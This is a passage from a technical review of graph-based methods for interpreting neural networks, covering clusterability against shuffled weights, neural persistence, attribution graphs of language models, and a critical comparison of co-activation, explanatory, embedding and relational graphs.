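Davis and colleagues kept edges only between units in consecutive layers but replaced each weight with an estimate of the mutual information between the two units' activations. Mutual information is never negative and does not depend on scale, so this graph avoids both problems that trained weights cause for graph algorithms. It is a functional graph limited to the network's own connections.

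Davis and colleagues tested their method on tiny networks that classified iris flowers or banknotes. In one of the iris networks, three of the five units in the last hidden layer had high betweenness, and the other two had ReLU outputs of zero. This result is correct but adds little, because a unit stuck at zero shares no information with any other, and you can find it by looking at its activation. They also coloured the communities in a diagram, but did not test whether the communities meant anything.

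To score how much input $i$ matters for class $j$, they multiplied the edge values along each path from the input to the class and added up the products:

$$\mathcal{A}_{ij} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{edges on the path}} I(\text{edge}).$$

The result does not measure an amount of information. If three edges in a row each carry the same two bits, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, although only two bits can reach the end. The result may still be useful for ranking inputs.

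The paper's check of these scores is evidence against them. Davis and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores with the mutual information between inputs and classes. The test's statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. Their scores had a statistic of 1.0 (*p* = 0.011), compared with 0.75 for SHAP and 0.25 for integrated gradients, two standard methods of scoring inputs. A statistic of 1.0 is the worst possible match and means that the two samples don't overlap at all, but Davis and colleagues took it as a win for their scores. Integrated gradients matched best. The *p*-values also equal those that a common approximation gives for two samples of four numbers each. That fits the iris and banknote data, which have four input features, but not the MNIST pictures that Davis and colleagues say they used.

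### Clusters compared with shuffled weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used the trained weights themselves. Each edge is the absolute value of a weight or, between two convolutional filters, the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that connects them. They divided the units into $k$ clusters and scored the division by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

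$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of its units. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it. In the seven-unit network with six strong and six weak edges, the two groups have an n-cut of 0.6/8.6 + 0.6/4.6, or 0.20. On average, then, 10% of a group's edge weight leads out of it.

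Finding the lowest n-cut is computationally hard, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with *spectral clustering*. It computes the first $k$ eigenvectors of the matrix $I - D^{-1}A$, where $A$ holds the edge weights and $D$ the units' strengths. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers. K-means then sorts the units into clusters, using each unit's $k$ numbers as coordinates. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study, used the same score and algorithm.

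The most useful part of the method is its null model. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network and repeated this 50 times, or 100 times for the ImageNet networks. The shuffled networks have the same layers and the same set of weights in each layer, so any clusters that come only from the layered shape appear in them too. The table shows n-cuts with 12 clusters. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, L1 is a penalty on the size of the weights, and pruning here removed 90% of the weights.

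| Network | Trained | Shuffled (average) | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
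| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

So a layered graph of trained weights can contain more cluster structure than chance would produce, but the clusters are not well separated. In the pruned MLPs with dropout, about 70% of a cluster's edge weight leads out of it, compared with 77% after shuffling. In ResNet-50, the share is 34.4%, compared with 34.9% after shuffling, which is a gap of 60 standard deviations but only half a percentage point. These differences are statistically solid, but most would disappoint an engineer who hoped to study each cluster separately.

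The L1 result looks like a dramatic failure, but I think of it as partly an artefact of the score.

 

Shuffling a very sparse network can split it into small disconnected pieces, each with a cut of zero. Filan and colleagues saw this in some networks trained with another penalty, L2, and retrained them until it no longer happened. The small convolutional networks are a clearer failure, because their shuffled versions have ordinary n-cuts that are still lower than those of the trained networks.

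With two clusters instead of 12, no trained MLP was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. This is probably because the best two-way division separates early layers from late ones, with or without shuffling, like the spurious communities in the example with four equal layers. If pruning leaves a tenth of the weights in each layer, all of similar size, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of 0.34. The measured values were close to this, at 0.31 to 0.33 both before and after shuffling.

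Filan and colleagues also tested where the clusters come from. They trained MLPs on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should encourage it to process each half separately. After pruning, the n-cut of the networks that added was 0.72 below that of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for the other networks. With pictures of clothing, however, the gap was almost the same in both versions (0.41 and 0.35). The n-cut doesn't show whether any cluster corresponds to one half of the picture.

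Another experiment used images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Mostafa and Mondal's random-label experiment lacked this control. The results show that clusters come from learning and not from the training procedure alone. They also show that clusters need not be meaningful, since these networks had only noise to learn and yet differed more from their shuffles than the pruned digit networks without dropout did.

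Unlike these experiments, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) removes clusters to see what they do, but it doesn't keep the layered graph. For each prompt, the method uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for the predicted token, then connects neurons that are often selected for the same prompts. It finds communities with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, and tests on new prompts whether each community is necessary and sufficient for the prediction. In a check of the gradient step, the top 40 neurons for arithmetic prompts included 61% to 93% of the arithmetic neurons that an earlier study had found.

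### Neural persistence

*Persistent homology* tracks how a graph's connectivity changes as a threshold moves, whereas a cut divides the graph once. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) applies persistent homology to one layer of weights at a time.

The method first divides the absolute value of every weight by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. It then takes the units on both sides of one layer of weights, removes all the edges and puts them back from strongest to weakest. Each unit starts as a separate piece. Whenever an edge of weight $w$ joins two pieces, the method records $1-w$, and it ignores edges within a piece. The neural persistence of the layer is

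$$\mathrm{NP} = \Bigl(\sum_{\text{joins}} (1-w)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

For a whole network, Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's value by the maximum for its size and average over the layers.

In the seven-unit example, the first layer of weights connects two inputs to three hidden units. Three edges with a weight of 1 join these units into two pieces, and each contributes 0 to the persistence. An edge with a weight of 0.1 then joins the two pieces, so the persistence is 0.9. If all six edges had a weight of 1, the persistence would be 0. Persistence is therefore high when many units are attached only by edges much weaker than the strongest weight in the network.

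Rieck and colleagues found that dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques that usually help training, raised persistence in networks that classified digits. They also proposed stopping training when persistence no longer rises. This requires no held-out data, whereas the usual method monitors the error on held-out examples and stops when it no longer improves. On pictures of clothing, across 625 settings, their criterion stopped training half an epoch earlier on average (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. They say the criterion needs more work for convolutional layers.

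Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested whether neural persistence depends on how the weights are arranged within each layer by shuffling them, as Filan and colleagues had done. In networks without hidden layers, shuffling changed persistence a lot. In deeper networks, the arrangement mattered only in the first layer. In later layers, shuffling mostly changed persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as it varies between training runs, and no statistical test found a difference.

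Persistence mostly reflects the variance of the weights. Girrbach and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between persistence and the logarithm of this variance in deep networks. The variance is much simpler and requires no graph, and it can also be used to decide when to stop training. When they used it instead of persistence, training lasted two epochs longer on average and accuracy was slightly higher.

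Dividing by the largest weight is another weakness. If one weight in another layer of the example network doubled from 1 to 2, all the values in the first layer would halve and its persistence would rise from 0.9 to 1.29, although none of its weights had changed.

This can be true even though Filan and colleagues found clusters. One explanation may be that they shuffled all layers at once, and about half of the weights in their MLPs are in the first layer, where Girrbach and colleagues also found structure. Another could be that a cluster can extend through several layers, which a measure of one layer at a time cannot detect. Shuffling one layer at a time and recomputing the n-cut would show which explanation is right.

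Girrbach and colleagues proposed a measure that covers the whole network, *deep graph persistence*. A path is only as strong as its weakest edge, so they score each pair of an input $a$ and an output $b$ by the best path between them:

$$\Theta(a,b) = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b}\ \min_{\text{edges on the path}} w.$$

They then compute persistence on the table of these scores. This takes little computation because the layers let one work out the best paths one layer at a time. The new measure no longer follows the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. They conclude that it is still hard to judge from the weights alone how well a network will generalise.

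The measure did better at detecting corrupted pictures once each weight was multiplied by the activation entering it. Given ten CIFAR-10 pictures with some pixels blacked out, the new measure detected the problem 26% of the time, compared with 16% for an earlier method based on neural persistence and 5% for the network's output probabilities. But for noisy pictures of clothing, the output probabilities did better (5.8% against 4.1%).

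### Attribution graphs of language models

A network's weights are the same for every input, but a question such as why a language model wrote "basketball" is about one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built *attribution graphs* to answer such questions in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They studied a small 18-layer model and Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has an MLP that processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate these MLPs. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reproducing activations. Each feature can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

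For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add corrections for its errors and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they have on that prompt. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model, and the direct effects between features are now linear. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error corrections and the likely next tokens. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

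$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so each edge is a definite share of what made the feature active.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right initial letters, and from there to the output. Reversing the activation of the features for a word weakened the features for its initial.

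Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token, so the graph is acyclic. This makes it easy to add up indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

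Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature and a "sport" feature provide 75% and 25% of the input to a "basketball" feature. The output gets 50% of its input from "basketball" and 25% from each of the other two. The influence of "Michael Jordan" on the output is then 0.625, made up of 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through "basketball". No path has more than two steps, so $A^3$ and all higher powers are zero. If the graph had cycles, an effect could keep circulating, and one would need something like PageRank's damping factor to keep the sum finite.

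These path sums also guide pruning. A graph can have millions of edges. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of graph for models that also process images.

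The wiring fixes the average path length in the computational graph, but now the average can vary with the prompt. It also depends on the transcoder. For one prompt about capital cities, the average was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer average was lower because that transcoder merges chains of similar features into one. A short path may therefore reflect the choice of transcoder more than the model's computation.

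### How far the edges can be trusted

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the earlier feature had on the later one. Removing a feature and measuring the effect gives far better evidence of influence than correlating activations. In the sum 36 + 59, reversing the features for the final digit 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing those for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers.

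The transcoder is only an approximation. Without error corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Adding the corrections makes the outputs match by design, but the mechanism may differ. When the researchers changed a feature in both the original and the replacement, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The error corrections also have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past one.

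Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. For a general picture, one can compute a fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by bringing in co-activation:

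$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathrm{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The adjusted weight between two features is zero if they are never active together or if they have no connection. This avoids the problem of the copied unit in the co-activation graph. The paper cautions that the co-activation term can dominate the result.

*DifFRACT* (2026) compares attribution graphs with co-activation as ways of selecting features to change image-generating models' built-in preferences for certain colours. In SD3.5-medium, features selected by attribution graph succeeded more often and destroyed the pictured object less often, though they still destroyed it about a third of the time.

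### Grouping features

A pruned attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine those with the same role into *supernodes*. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the table of edges, among other methods, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed, so they grouped the features by hand.

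*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their profiles of incoming and outgoing effects. This can group features with the same role even if no edges connect them, so it suits a layered graph better than searching for densely connected groups. ADAG's test case was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Llama 3.1 8B answers by first retrieving the state and then its capital.

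Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. On questions of the same kind, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is a good result, but the method relies on the meanings of the nodes and uses little graph theory. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences this way and had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to examine.

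### Triangles and cycles

Cuts, communities, betweenness, path sums and connected pieces can therefore be informative on a graph that keeps its layers, if the edge weights are suitable and the null model has the same layers, but measures based on triangles, such as the clustering coefficient, cannot. Rieck and colleagues trained some networks without hidden layers to about 91% accuracy on digits and deliberately trained others badly, to between 38% and 65%. The clustering coefficient did not distinguish the two groups, but neural persistence did. Davis and colleagues suggest studying networks with a low clustering coefficient, although the coefficient is always 0 in their graph of a plain feed-forward network.

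Triangles also matter for the homology of loops, which Rieck and colleagues leave for future work. If edge directions are ignored, a fully connected layer between $n$ and $m$ units has $(n-1)(m-1)$ independent loops, whatever its trained weights are. Persistent homology usually measures how long a loop lasts before triangles fill it in. Without triangles, the loops in a layered graph never fill in, so the method can record only the weight at which each one appears.

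Attribution graphs have no directed cycles either, but they have triangles, because edges can skip layers. For example, "Michael Jordan" affects the output directly and through "basketball", so the three nodes form a triangle. These triangles depend on the prompt and on what the model has learned, unlike those that a skip connection adds to the computational graph, so they might be worth counting.

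## What the graphs share, where they differ, and which analyses each allows

Horta compares the four graphs in the literature review of his thesis. He says the explanatory and embedding graphs keep the layered, bipartite shape of the original network, which limits what graph methods can find. The relational graph doesn't have this shape, but it is meant to show which architectures perform well, not to explain a trained network. His own co-activation graph, he writes, "enables the use of any method from graph theory or network science".

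He compares rival methods with his own and judges them mainly by the shape of their graphs, on which his method does well. If he had asked which graph shows where in a picture a unit responds, the explanatory graph would have ranked first. But his statements about shape are easy to check, because each group described how it built its graph.

### Checking the comparison

The explanatory graph is layered and bipartite, as Horta says. Community detection and rankings within a layer can be informative on layered graphs, so his conclusion that the graph is "not suitable for graph algorithms and metrics" doesn't follow from its shape. A better reason for it is that the graph's edges represent displacements, which standard algorithms ignore.

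Horta describes the embedding graph as layered, acyclic, directed and bipartite if one considers only the nodes and edges for hidden units. Even then, the published graph is neither directed nor acyclic. Its edges have no direction, so it can have many cycles. For example, two units in one layer and two in the next form a cycle if strong positive weights join each of the first two to each of the other two. The restriction also leaves out the photographs, which make the graph neither layered nor bipartite and are a large part of the reason for building it. Just before giving this description, Horta reports that a community algorithm found clusters of images in the graph.

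In their 2021 paper, Horta and colleagues made a different comparison, which seems fairer. They called the embedding graph the idea most similar to their own, but said it focuses on connecting inputs to hidden units, while theirs focuses on how units relate to each other and to the outputs.

Horta describes the purpose of the relational graph correctly but doesn't mention that it normally ignores the trained weights, which is the more basic reason it can't explain a trained network. You et al. did extract one such graph from trained weights, but the result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the units. A designer can also make the relational graph bipartite, as Arya and Lee did with some of theirs.

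The claim that the co-activation graph allows "any method" is too strong. Correlations have no direction, so methods for directed graphs, such as the search for strongly connected components, do not apply. Horta could use Louvain and PageRank only after discarding the negative correlations. He justifies the claim by saying the graph resembles complex systems such as the functional graphs of brains, but he gives no measurement of this resemblance.

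His own analyses also depend less on the graph's shape than one might expect, since communities, degree, PageRank, clusters of node vectors and link prediction don't need triangles. The co-activation graph does gain direct edges between distant layers. An early filter can have an edge to the output "frog", whereas in the computational graph of a plain network only the last hidden layer has edges to the outputs. These direct edges help give hidden units a first label, whether or not the layered shape blocks other analyses.

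### The four graphs side by side

The table describes the graphs as their inventors first published them. "Units" includes convolutional filters.

| | Explanatory graph | Embedding graph | Relational graph | Co-activation graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Part patterns, many per filter | Photographs, and two nodes per unit | Groups of units, repeated in every layer | Units, including the outputs |
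| Meaning of an edge | Two patterns keep a stable displacement | A photograph activates a unit unusually strongly or weakly, or an unusually high or low weight joins two units | Two nodes exchange activations in every round | The activations of two units rise and fall together |
| Source of edges | Activations | Activations and weights | Design | Activations |
| Data needed | Cropped pictures of one kind of object | The photographs to be grouped | None to build the graph | A sample of inputs |
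| Direction | Upward, if one adds it | None | None | None |
| Layers | Edges only between adjacent graph layers | Edges between units only in adjacent layers; photographs link to any layer | No layers | Edges between any layers |
| Triangles | Never | Yes, each with one photograph | If the designer includes them | Yes |
| Purpose | Separating and locating object parts | Running graph algorithms on learned features | Finding wirings that predict well | Explaining a trained network |
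| Evidence | Stable positions; finding heads from three labels | Agreement between communities and labels | Errors of networks trained with each wiring | Groups of classes; effects of activating and removing units |

The embedding and co-activation graphs average each filter's feature map into one number, while the explanatory graph locates several positions in it. In the relational graph, each node passes on whole feature maps, but the measures computed on the graph don't use their contents.

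None of the four graphs has edges that measure how much one unit influences another on a particular input. The embedding graph's weights come closest, but even a large weight has no effect when the earlier unit is inactive.

### What each measure can show

Nearly any algorithm will run on nearly any graph. Louvain finds communities even in a network with random weights, and PageRank will rank its units. A result is informative about a trained network only if it differs from what the same procedure gives for an untrained network or a suitably shuffled graph. A claim about what the network uses also requires changing the network and checking whether the predicted effect occurs.

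The clustering coefficient is always 0 in the explanatory graph, and the designer sets it in the relational graph. It can reflect training in the other two, but in practice neither covers the full range from 0 to 1. In the embedding graph, the neighbours of any node split into two sets with no edges inside either, because the whole graph splits into three such sets. A node with 100 neighbours therefore has a clustering coefficient of at most 2,500/4,950, or 0.505. In the co-activation graph, the limit is at the low end, because correlations produce triangles even among random mixtures of signals. A value of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum in the embedding graph but might be unremarkable in the co-activation graph.

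Average path length has a clear meaning in the relational graph, where it is the average number of rounds one node needs to influence another, but the design again determines it. In the explanatory graph for VGG-16, every upward path from the bottom layer to the top has exactly three steps. If the direction of the links is ignored, the average path length probably depends mostly on the number of patterns and on the 15 links per pattern that Zhang and colleagues chose.

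Path length can vary with training in the embedding graph, but a larger sample tends to make the network look more compact because paths can take shortcuts through the photographs. In the co-activation graph, path length depends on the threshold and is undefined if the graph falls into separate pieces. This can easily happen, because a unit that outputs zero for every picture has no defined correlation with any other unit. One would have to leave out such units or measure only the largest piece.

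Looking for communities has been the most productive use of graph analysis. Communities in the embedding graph matched the photographs' labels better than chance, and those in the co-activation graph separated animals from vehicles after training but not before. Both results are informative about the networks, but neither group showed that the graph was needed to get them. The relational graph has only the communities that its designer puts in. For an ordinary dense layer it is the complete graph, so no division of it has a modularity above zero. Nobody seems to have looked for communities in the explanatory graph.

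The choice of algorithm can hide some of the structure, because some algorithms, such as Louvain, put every node into exactly one community. On the clothing data, Louvain grouped the output for bags with the shoes. Horta then drew the graph with ForceAtlas2, a layout method that pulls connected nodes together, and the bag output ended up near the tops and coats. He suggests that it belongs to both groups and that a method allowing overlaps would show this. That is plausible, but a drawing reduces thousands of correlations to two dimensions, so nearness on the page is only weak evidence.

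*Signed* graphs, which keep negative edges, are another option. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) makes one for each of 64 points inside a transformer, from the activations of 4,096 units on 1,000 samples. Each unit keeps the 20 correlations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. The number of communities per layer ranges from 6 to 87. The paper also defines a *participation coefficient*, which measures how a unit's edges spread over communities. If $k_i$ is the total absolute weight of unit $i$'s edges and $k_{ic}$ the part that goes to community $c$, it is

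$$p_i = 1-\sum_c\left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2.$$

A unit with all its edges in one community scores 0, and a unit with its edges split evenly between two communities scores 0.5. This score could quantify the observation about bags. Keeping 20 edges per unit also avoids a single threshold for the whole graph, but it makes degree less useful, since even a weakly correlated unit gets 20 edges.

The designs of three of the graphs limit what a centrality ranking can mean. In the explanatory graph, for example, patterns in the same layer can differ in centrality only through their links from lower layers. In the relational graph, a node has a high degree because the designer gave it many connections.

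Standardising the activations limits how many edges a unit can have in the embedding graph. In any dataset, at most a quarter of the values can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean, so the two nodes for a unit together have edges to at most a quarter of the photographs, however important the unit is. The exact number depends on the shape of the unit's distribution. The degree of a photograph may be more useful, since it counts the units that respond unusually to that photograph and could help to find odd ones in a dataset.

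The co-activation graph has no such limits, and its rankings do change with training, but their meaning is less clear. Gross and Spieker describe a unit with high PageRank as one that correlates strongly with many other influential units. Here "influential" can only mean having a high PageRank, because the graph doesn't measure influence on the output.

### Predicting missing links

Link prediction estimates which edges are missing from an incomplete graph, such as friendships that a social network hasn't recorded. Horta describes three methods. The simplest counts the neighbours that two nodes share. The *Adamic–Adar* score counts them too, but gives less weight to those with many edges of their own. If $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, the score is

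$$A(x,y)=\sum_{u\in N(x)\cap N(y)}\frac{1}{\log|N(u)|}.$$

If two nodes share one neighbour with 10 edges and another with 1,000, the first contributes three quarters of the score. Personalised PageRank, the third method, also takes account of longer paths.

Counting shared neighbours doesn't work for predicting edges in a layered graph. Two nodes can share a neighbour only if they are in the same layer or two layers apart, and a layered graph has no edges between such nodes, so the method would predict only impossible edges. This rules it out for the explanatory graph and for the embedding graph without its photographs. Personalised PageRank can still give sensible scores on layered graphs.

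The larger problem is that most of these graphs have no unknown edges to predict. Building a co-activation graph already requires computing every correlation, so if two units have no edge, their correlation was at or below the threshold. In a relational graph, an absent edge is a connection the designer left out. A high score would at most be a reason to try adding it, and one would have to train the new network to see if it helped.

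Link prediction becomes useful when someone adds nodes whose edges are unknown, as Horta did with bird attributes. Such predictions can show what information a network's activations contain, but not whether the network uses it.

Link prediction on the embedding graph could test the assumption of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues that an unusually high weight means two units are positively correlated. One could hide some of the edges between photographs and units and try to predict them from the remaining graph. If the predictions were better with the edges that come from weights than with shuffled versions of those edges, this would support the assumption.

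### Which graph suits which task

The explanatory graph is the obvious choice for locating object parts, because it is the only one of the four that records where a part is. Its main practical drawback is that it needs cropped pictures and a separate network for each kind of object.

It also can't show which parts matter for the classification. Zhang and colleagues compared maps of their patterns with maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that contribute most to a network's output. Their patterns covered the whole animal fairly evenly, while Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts. Zhang and colleagues present the even coverage as an advantage, which it is for finding parts, but Grad-CAM's map is probably more useful for explaining why the network answered "horse".

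The embedding graph is suitable for grouping images, whereas the co-activation graph in its original form has no nodes for them. But a comparison with k-means, a much simpler method, is still missing. The graph would be easier to justify for explaining why two photographs were grouped together, because the units they share appear as paths between them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say that a more relevant evaluation would analyse the meanings captured by the graph.

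The co-activation graph can suggest which units are important, and in several experiments removing the top-ranked units did the most damage. However, it can't distinguish an important unit from a redundant one with the same activations. Anyone who can run the network can test the suggested units by removing them and measuring the loss, so the graph mainly saves time by reducing the number of units to test. For a single input, an attribution graph is better because its edges estimate influence directly.

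Horta proposes, but has not carried out, a sharper test than measuring total accuracy. If the central units of the shoe community matter for shoes in particular, removing them should make the network worse at recognising sandals than at recognising coats. Removing an equally damaging set of units from the coat community should impair recognition of coats more than sandals. This result would be good evidence for both the communities and the ranking, since removing units that matter for everything would impair recognition of both classes.

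**Finding classes the model confuses.** With labelled test pictures, one can count the network's mistakes, usually in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gave each answer for each true class. This table is a small weighted graph of the classes, and *The Confusion is Real* (2026) applies network science to it. The table also records the direction of mistakes, since a network may often call trucks cars but seldom call cars trucks. A correlation between two outputs is the same both ways. Horta added up the mistakes in both directions before comparing them with his graph, so his test could not detect this difference.

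The co-activation graph has two possible advantages over a confusion matrix. It doesn't need labels, so it could suggest likely confusions for a collection of unlabelled pictures, although its similarity scores only weakly predicted mistakes on ImageNet. A table of correlations between the outputs doesn't need labels either, and is much smaller. The graph also includes hidden units. Horta argues that this makes it potentially suitable for studying the role of separate layers, which a confusion matrix alone can't reveal. This is the better argument for using the graph, but he would have to show that changing the shared units it identifies reduces the confusion.

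**Choosing an architecture.** Only the relational graph allows this, and searching through its designs can take fairly little compute. Jiaxuan You and colleagues found that results from 52 sampled graphs had a correlation of 0.90 with the pattern from all 3,942. Training one of their small MLPs took about five minutes on one graphics processor, so five runs for each of the 52 graphs would take about 22 hours, compared with about 68 days for the full set.

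The graph covers only the wiring inside layers, so the results don't show how deep a network should be or where its skip connections should go. The improvement in accuracy was small, and the sparse networks ran more slowly than the dense ones despite the matched budgets, because the program that You and colleagues used implemented a missing connection by setting a weight to zero in a full-sized table. They expected better software for sparse networks to narrow this gap.

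### Studies that use more than one graph

No published study seems to build two or more of these four graphs from one network and compare the results. Horta says that a direct, quantitative comparison of his method with alternatives is "not possible at the moment", because his method explains networks from a new perspective. But several of the tasks above have ordinary scores, such as the accuracy lost after removing a set of units, and these scores can be used to compare any methods that pick units.

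His graph of birds comes close to a comparison of the two graphs, because it combines a co-activation graph with photographs linked to units as in the embedding graph. He kept the edges for unusually strong activations and dropped those for unusual absence. He could have compared the two graphs by predicting the birds' attributes once from correlations between the units and once from the embedding graph's weight-based edges.

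*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares related graphs more directly. It clusters the units of a trained network using a graph whose edges come either from the weights, as in Filan and colleagues' work, or from correlations between activations. It then divides each cluster by layer and compares the resulting subclusters with random ones, by disabling their units and by generating images that activate them. Some clusters made from weights alone were important to the network or responded to consistent features. This is further evidence that a layered graph can be informative, but the study doesn't include the explanatory, embedding or relational graph.

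Another approach is to find groups with one kind of edge and measure influence with another. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* takes its communities from correlations and combines them with the *Jacobian*, a table $J$ of how much a small change in each input unit changes each output unit. If community $a$ has $n_a$ units and community $b$ has $n_b$, the influence of $b$ on $a$ is

$$K_{ab}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a n_b}}\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{j\in b}J_{ij}.$$

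If both communities have four units and every entry of $J$ between them is 0.1, the influence is 1.6/4, or 0.4. Positive and negative entries can cancel, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the communities are independent. But a group of units that is active together with another and has no effect on it would no longer look influential, as it could in the co-activation graph alone.

The paper uses 31 pairs of adjacent layers to test whether the table $K$ changes most between the layers where the communities rearrange most. Matching units by number makes sense in a transformer because its skip connections add each layer's output to the same list of values. In a plain dense network, the numbering would be arbitrary. But $K$ depends on the communities as well as on $J$, so rearranging the communities can change $K$ even if $J$ stays the same.

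Surveys give little help in choosing among the four graphs. The section on explanation in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) covers networks that take graphs as inputs, whereas the four graphs here describe the network itself. A typical method in that section looks for the small part of the input graph that is most informative about a prediction, such as the few transactions that made a network classify an account as fraudulent. No survey seems to compare the four graphs, so Horta's short review is the most direct comparison in print.

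A proper comparison would not be hard to set up. Zhang and colleagues and Horta both fine-tuned VGG-16 and used the same collection of bird photographs, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also used VGG-16. One could build the explanatory, embedding and co-activation graphs from a single network trained to recognise bird species, and use each graph to pick 50 filters that should matter for telling blue jays from albatrosses. Removing each set, and random sets from the same layers, would show which graph is best for finding those filters. The relational graph could not be included, because for an ordinary VGG-16 it is the complete graph and provides no basis for choosing one filter over another.
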